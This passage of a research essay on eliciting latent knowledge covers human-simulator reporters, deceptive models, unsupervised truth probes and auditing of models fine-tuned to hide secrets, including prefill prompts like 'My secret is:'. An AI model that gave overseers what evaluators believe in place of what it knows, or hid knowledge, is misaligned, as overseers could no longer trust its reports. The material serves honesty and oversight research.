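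The study of the Jacobian lens reports a higher rate, but on an easier task. Sonnet 4.5 named the injected concept up to 54% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues had begun the model's reply with the claim that it had detected a thought, so the model only had to name the concept. They also injected lens vectors, which by definition make the model more likely to say the word. The model did not write the word earlier in its reply, so the vector did more than make the word more likely everywhere. Even so, naming a concept after a prewritten claim of detection doesn't show that the model would have noticed it unaided.

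## What this means for eliciting latent knowledge

Anyone can check a model's count of the cats in a passage by counting them again. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report what it has worked out about a situation when its developers don't know the answer and can't check it.

### The diamond and two reporters

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system controls so many devices that no person can follow its plans. A network called the predictor takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show, and the system carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would look good only because a thief has tampered with the camera or left a fake diamond. To predict the video correctly in such a case, the predictor must compute what the thief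 will do, so it holds information that the video doesn't show.

An obvious remedy is to add a second output, the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The developers train it on simple scenes where they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's internal representation into the terms of the question. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, for example, the translator searches those points for the diamond. The other, the human simulator, answers with what a person would conclude from the video.

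People judge the training scenes correctly, so the two reporters give the same answers. When a thief leaves a perfect fake, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. If people mislabel some training scenes, training even favours the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

A penalty on complexity might favour the translator, because it doesn't need a full model of human reasoning. But the translator becomes more complex as the predictor's representation differs more from human concepts, and at some point the simulator is simpler. The simulator may have a further advantage in a language model, which has learned from human text and so probably already represents what people tend to believe.

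### Inarticulate, deceptive or ignorant

Christiano and colleagues look for cases in which a model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer and knows it is wrong. A miscounting model fits this description only in part. Qwen3-8B's hidden states contain the number of cats, but there is no sign that the model is choosing to write a different one.

An inarticulate model has the answer in its hidden state but loses it in the steps between there and the output. A deceptive model could output the answer but gives a false one because that serves a goal. The human simulator could also output the truth, but it only gives the answers that training rewarded and need not have such a goal. An ignorant model does not have the answer.

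A single wrong answer isn't enough to identify why a model failed. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake and the model answers "yes" when asked whether the diamond is still there, it may have missed the theft, its threshold may be so far off that it answers "yes" to everything, or it may be repeating what a guard would believe.

The pattern of errors over many questions is more informative. Inarticulate models also fail on questions that people can check, and their errors often depend on the wording or the answer labels. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, answered YES to every logic problem it was given. A human simulator is wrong only where people would be fooled, so ordinary testing can expose many inarticulate models but not a perfect simulator. A probe at chance suggests that the model doesn't know the answer, while an accurate probe is compatible with both inarticulacy and human simulation.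 The hardest case is a model that is inarticulate only about things people can't check, perhaps because those things have no name.

### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find answers in hidden states without telling the probe which answers were right. They turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", exactly one of which is true. A linear probe assigns them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises

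(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared difference is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The squared minimum pushes the smaller one towards 0, so the probe can't succeed by outputting 0.5 for everything. Burns and colleagues also subtract the average hidden state for each ending, so that the probe doesn't just learn whether a statement ends in "Yes" or "No".

Across five older models and ten datasets, this probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues shifted the models' decision threshold so that each answer came up half the time, the models' own accuracy rose to 67.2%, which closed more than half of their gap with the first probe.

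Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A method for eliciting knowledge should stay accurate in this way when the model is misled, but the prompt didn't mislead most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA. The training doesn't determine which of the probe's two sides means "true". They chose the side that gave the higher accuracy on the test set, which requires some labels, though they describe a way to avoid this in principle.

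*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy the same condition. Let h be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't, and let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero even though the probe only detects whether the question mentions an animal.

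The proof shows that such a function exists, but a linear probe can compute it only if the hidden state encodes whether the feature and the ending go together, as in "animal and Yes, or no animal and No". Farquhar and colleagues found that this can happen. They randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to film-review prompts for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. The probe's accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, and in many runs the probe perfectly separated prompts with "Banana" from those with "Shed".

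In another version, the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of each film, and the probe learned Alice's opinion. This result is closer to the human simulator, but the prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so her opinion was the best prediction of the next word regardless of the review.

Later unsupervised methods have a similar weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces a method that searches for a set of labels that are consistent and mutually predictable according to the model. It reports that the method did no better than guessing when the right answer was whichever of two poems mentioned the sun, because nothing in the model singles out that preference. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that a dataset may contain features that people can't detect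 and that are more prominent to the model than truth. An answer that a model can't express may well be less prominent than many other features of its hidden state.

### A proof that feedback is not enough

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the problem of the two reporters into a theorem. They represent the world as a causal diagram, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. An agent observes some of the variables, o, receives a question that names a variable Y, and answers with a value. An answer y is honest if it is the most probable value according to the agent's own beliefs:

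P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other value y′

An answer is truthful if it matches the world. When an agent has enough information and ability, the honest answer is also the truthful one, so developers can reward honesty by rewarding truth.

Eliciting latent knowledge is difficult because the reward comes from an evaluator who may be wrong. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that judges whether code is correct while an engineer grades its verdicts. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 training programs contain a bug that the engineer always overlooks. An honest model earns 990 rewards, and a model that predicts the engineer's verdict earns 1,000. An agent is robustly capable if it gives the highest-reward answers however the distribution of the variables changes. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator's mistakes are learnable, as in this example, every robustly capable agent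 becomes an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes need not have this effect.

The impossibility theorem applies to an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The proof compares an agent that aims to give the true value with one that aims to match the evaluator. Both agents give the same answers in training and earn full reward, so a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally successful agents may produce either one. In at least one situation outside training, the evaluator is wrong and the two agents' goals require different answers.

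"Impossible" here means that no such method can guarantee an honest agent. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the simulator is, and it depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, though nobody has shown that they favour honest ones. The theorem also doesn't rule out feedback that depends on the model's hidden states, which might distinguish two agents that behave identically.

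In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to influence which solution a model learns by describing the evaluator in each prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to check users' sums for evaluators who differed in how much they rewarded agreeing with a wrong sum. When the prompt then described an evaluator stricter than any in training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions, though three of the nine runs didn't improve. But the researchers computed the rewards from the correct sums, and the stricter training evaluators gave a higher reward for rejecting a wrong sum than for accepting it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method works when nobody knows the right answer.

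### When the question has no counterpart in the model

The theorem assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that each variable has a unique name, and that the agent can give any value as an answer. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that advanced systems may not meet these conditions. If the agent's beliefs include no variable Y, the probabilities in the definition of honesty don't exist, so an answer about Y is neither honest nor dishonest.

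The agent may still have enough information to work out an answer, as the predictor does when it tracks every point in space. Someone can then define the honest answer through a translation from the agent's variables to Y. But several translations may fit all the training scenes. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with another real diamond. The answer should still be "yes" if the question is about any diamond, but not if it is about this particular stone. The simple training scenes never distinguished these two meanings, so a model that answers "yes" may not be hiding anything.

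The assumption that an honest answer is available can also fail. If someone asks a vision-language model for the exact outline of a nameless scribble and the model has no way to express it, the model can't give an honest answer, regardless of what training rewards. Requiring robust capability already rules out most models that can't express what they know, because a robustly capable agent always turns its beliefs into the answer with the highest reward.

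The core of the proof requires only two ways of answering that earn the same reward in training and differ elsewhere. It holds even without a shared language or robust capability outside training, but then there is no guarantee that either way of answering is honest. This makes elicitation harder, because a developer could avoid the evaluation simulator and still end up with a model that can't report what it represents.

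Inarticulateness is in one respect easier to correct than simulation. A model that fails on questions people can check earns less reward than one that answers them correctly, so feedback on those questions helps correct it. For example, Garcia's digit rows learned to read the count as soon as training included counting examples. Feedback on checkable questions would not correct a perfect simulator in this way.

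Christiano and colleagues call the difference between human and machine concepts "ontology mismatch". They imagine people adopting whatever model of the world predicts best, and warn that this model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People could then predict the video perfectly and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was safe.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

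An inarticulate model needs a different remedy depending on where it loses the answer. Most remedies also require someone to know something beforehand.

| What goes wrong | Remedy that should work | What someone must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is misplaced | Recalibration | How common each answer is, or some correct answers |
| The model misunderstands the task or the answer labels | Examples in the prompt | Correct answers to a few similar questions |
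| A stored word doesn't come up | A cue, such as the first letter | Part of the answer |
| The model links a name to its description but not the reverse | Reasoning in words | That the model can list candidates and check them |
| The model has no word for what it represents | A new name | Which examples have the property |
| The output rows don't read the answer, or a late layer overrides it | Fine-tuning | Correct answers to many similar questions |
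| The answer is readable in the hidden state but lost before the output | A probe | Correct answers to train it, and where to look |
| The model reports what the evaluator would believe | None of these by itself | Correct answers where the evaluator is wrong |

Recalibrating with the median margin as the threshold worked on the logic problems only because half of the conclusions were true. If 10 of 1,000 plans for the vault involve a theft, a threshold at the median rejects 500 plans, at least 490 of which are safe. To set the threshold correctly, developers need an estimate of how common theft is, which may be what they want to find out.

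Someone who doesn't know the answer's first letter can still use first letters as cues by trying all of them. But this produces a list of candidates, some of them wrong words that fit the letter, and they then have to choose between them. Reasoning in words needs the least outside knowledge, but it can fail when words lose the relevant detail, as they did for unfamiliar shapes. A human simulator could also write reasoning that is as convincing and wrong as its answers.

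Giving a property a new name requires examples of it, and nobody can pick out examples of a concept that only the model has. A measurement can sometimes select the examples instead, as Gemini's probabilities did.

Fine-tuning needs many correct answers and may not help with questions outside the training set. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes a model trained to match terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, with their identifiers. After training, the model rarely produced the right identifier for the 379 terms held out. Most of its successes were among the 40 terms for which it had sometimes produced the identifier before training. Identifiers are arbitrary codes, though, so the model had no general rule to learn. Fine-tuning may help more when there is such a rule, as in counting, where training on some passages can teach a model to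 count in others.

### Where the labels run out

Most of these remedies require correct answers, which people lack where elicitation matters most. The natural plan is to train a probe or a model on easy questions and use it on hard ones, but on easy questions the truth coincides with what people believe. If the model answers them well, the truth also coincides with what the model is about to write, so a probe could learn to detect any of the three.

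*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that when a probe is trained only where a model answers truthfully, the label "true" is identical to the label "what the model will answer". Ignoring the final tokens of the reply doesn't help, because the labels stay the same. The paper also describes a 2024 study of models fine-tuned to answer untruthfully in some contexts. Probes trained on the truthful contexts usually found the correct answer in the middle layers in the untruthful contexts, but in later layers they sometimes matched the false output. Ambiguous labels therefore don't always produce a probe that tracks the model's answer instead of the truth.

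When a model holds the correct answer to a checkable question but gives a wrong one, it is easier to tell whether a probe has learned the truth or the model's output. Garcia's probes can't merely have learned to predict what Qwen3-8B would write, because its answers were mostly wrong and so differed from the correct labels. But any careful reader would count the cats correctly, so the same labels can't show whether the probes learned the truth or what people believe.

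Drawing that distinction requires questions that most people would get wrong but someone can answer. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a person operate the vault and try to fool other people, then label what really happened. This rules out a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that gives the best conclusion people could reach with careful thought. Such a reporter would still miss a theft that relied on physics nobody knows.

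A small number of correct answers to hard questions could help distinguish the translator from the simulator. If the two disagree on 1% of hard questions, the chance that 500 randomly chosen ones include no disagreement is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The obstacle is getting correct answers to a fair sample of hard questions.

Even when all the labels are correct, a probe trained on one kind of statement may fail on another. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple statements was almost perfect on them from layer 4 onward. On the same kind of statement with "not" added, its AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, so it ranked false statements above true ones. It worked well on both kinds in the middle layers, but accuracy on the simple statements did not reveal this difference between layers.

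*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar problem in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but probes trained on sycophantic lies did not work on those five. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on each, so a general direction exists. But finding it required labels from every kind, and a developer can't know in advance whether the hard questions belong to one of those kinds.

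### Steering a clinical model

Correct labels and an accurate probe don't guarantee correct answers either. Basu and colleagues had physicians' labels for all their clinical cases and tried to make two models warn about hazards the models had missed. The table shows how many missed hazards each intervention corrected and how many correct warnings it removed.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct warnings removed |
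|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard features strengthened (Qwen 2.5 7B) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Vector added at layer 22, strength 5 (Qwen 2.5 7B) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Vector added at layer 23, strength 10 (Qwen 2.5 7B) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Steerling-8B routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. Turning up hazard concepts should have helped, but switching them off worked best, and adjusting random concepts corrected more cases than adjusting hazard concepts did. The corrections were therefore probably side effects of disturbing the model.

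Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into many separate features, and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. Strengthening the top 20 changed no results. They infer that later layers compensated for the change, but strengthening a random set of features had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too weak. Making it strong enough to change at least some replies would have tested this.

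The last two interventions each add a vector that points from the average hidden state for missed hazards to the average for detected ones. At strength 1, each vector removed as many correct warnings as it added. Higher strengths produced net gains of 11 and 15 correct warnings. These gains are hard to interpret because Basu and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the vectors caused among the 256 harmless cases. The vectors may only have made the model more likely to warn, whether or not there was a hazard. Some of the gains may also reflect only changes in wording, because the scoring software had overlooked many of the model's warnings.

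These failures are weaker evidence against using readable knowledge than the study suggests. Basu and colleagues pushed the models in fixed directions without first finding where the answer was lost, and they didn't try fine-tuning, which closed most of the gap in number comparison. They also propose using the probe as a separate alarm that alerts a person. This would bypass the model's output, but training the alarm would still require cases that physicians can judge.

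### Models trained to keep a secret

To test an elicitation method, researchers need to know in advance what the model is leaving unsaid. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to keep specific secrets. One version of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender but denied knowing the user's gender. A version of Llama 3.3 70B followed encoded instructions without revealing them. A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret using various tools.

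The most effective tools drew text from the model without using its hidden states. When the researchers began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" or had the model write the user's next message, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on gender and encoded instructions. These methods mostly failed for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English token. Asking for the word in another language helped.

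The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped the auditor, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret was in its hidden states for only some replies. A miscounting model is a better target for these tools because the count is often still in the state from which the model computes its answer.

A model that withholds a fact can usually express it, but has learned not to. Starting its reply with a prepared opening can get around the refusal, but it can't supply a missing word or make the output rows respond to a count. Shahgir and colleagues already used a prepared opening to get direct answers, and Qwen3VL-8B still mismatched many unfamiliar shapes. If a prepared opening brings out the answer, the model was probably withholding it or having trouble with the format. If the opening fails, the model may be unable to express the answer, or it may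 be withholding it more thoroughly, as the model with the secret word was.

That model comes closest to an inarticulate one, because its knowledge shapes its hints but it can't easily say the word itself. It still differs because it was trained on a narrow task, which can leave traces of its own. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the models without mixing in unrelated conversations, and the tools that read hidden states looked unrealistically effective.

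Researchers could avoid this problem by using models that are inarticulate without having been trained to be. For example, they could test an elicitation method on Qwen3-8B's counting errors, using the true counts only to score its answers. This would show whether the method can find an answer that the model fails to express, but not whether it can tell the truth from a mistake that its evaluators share.
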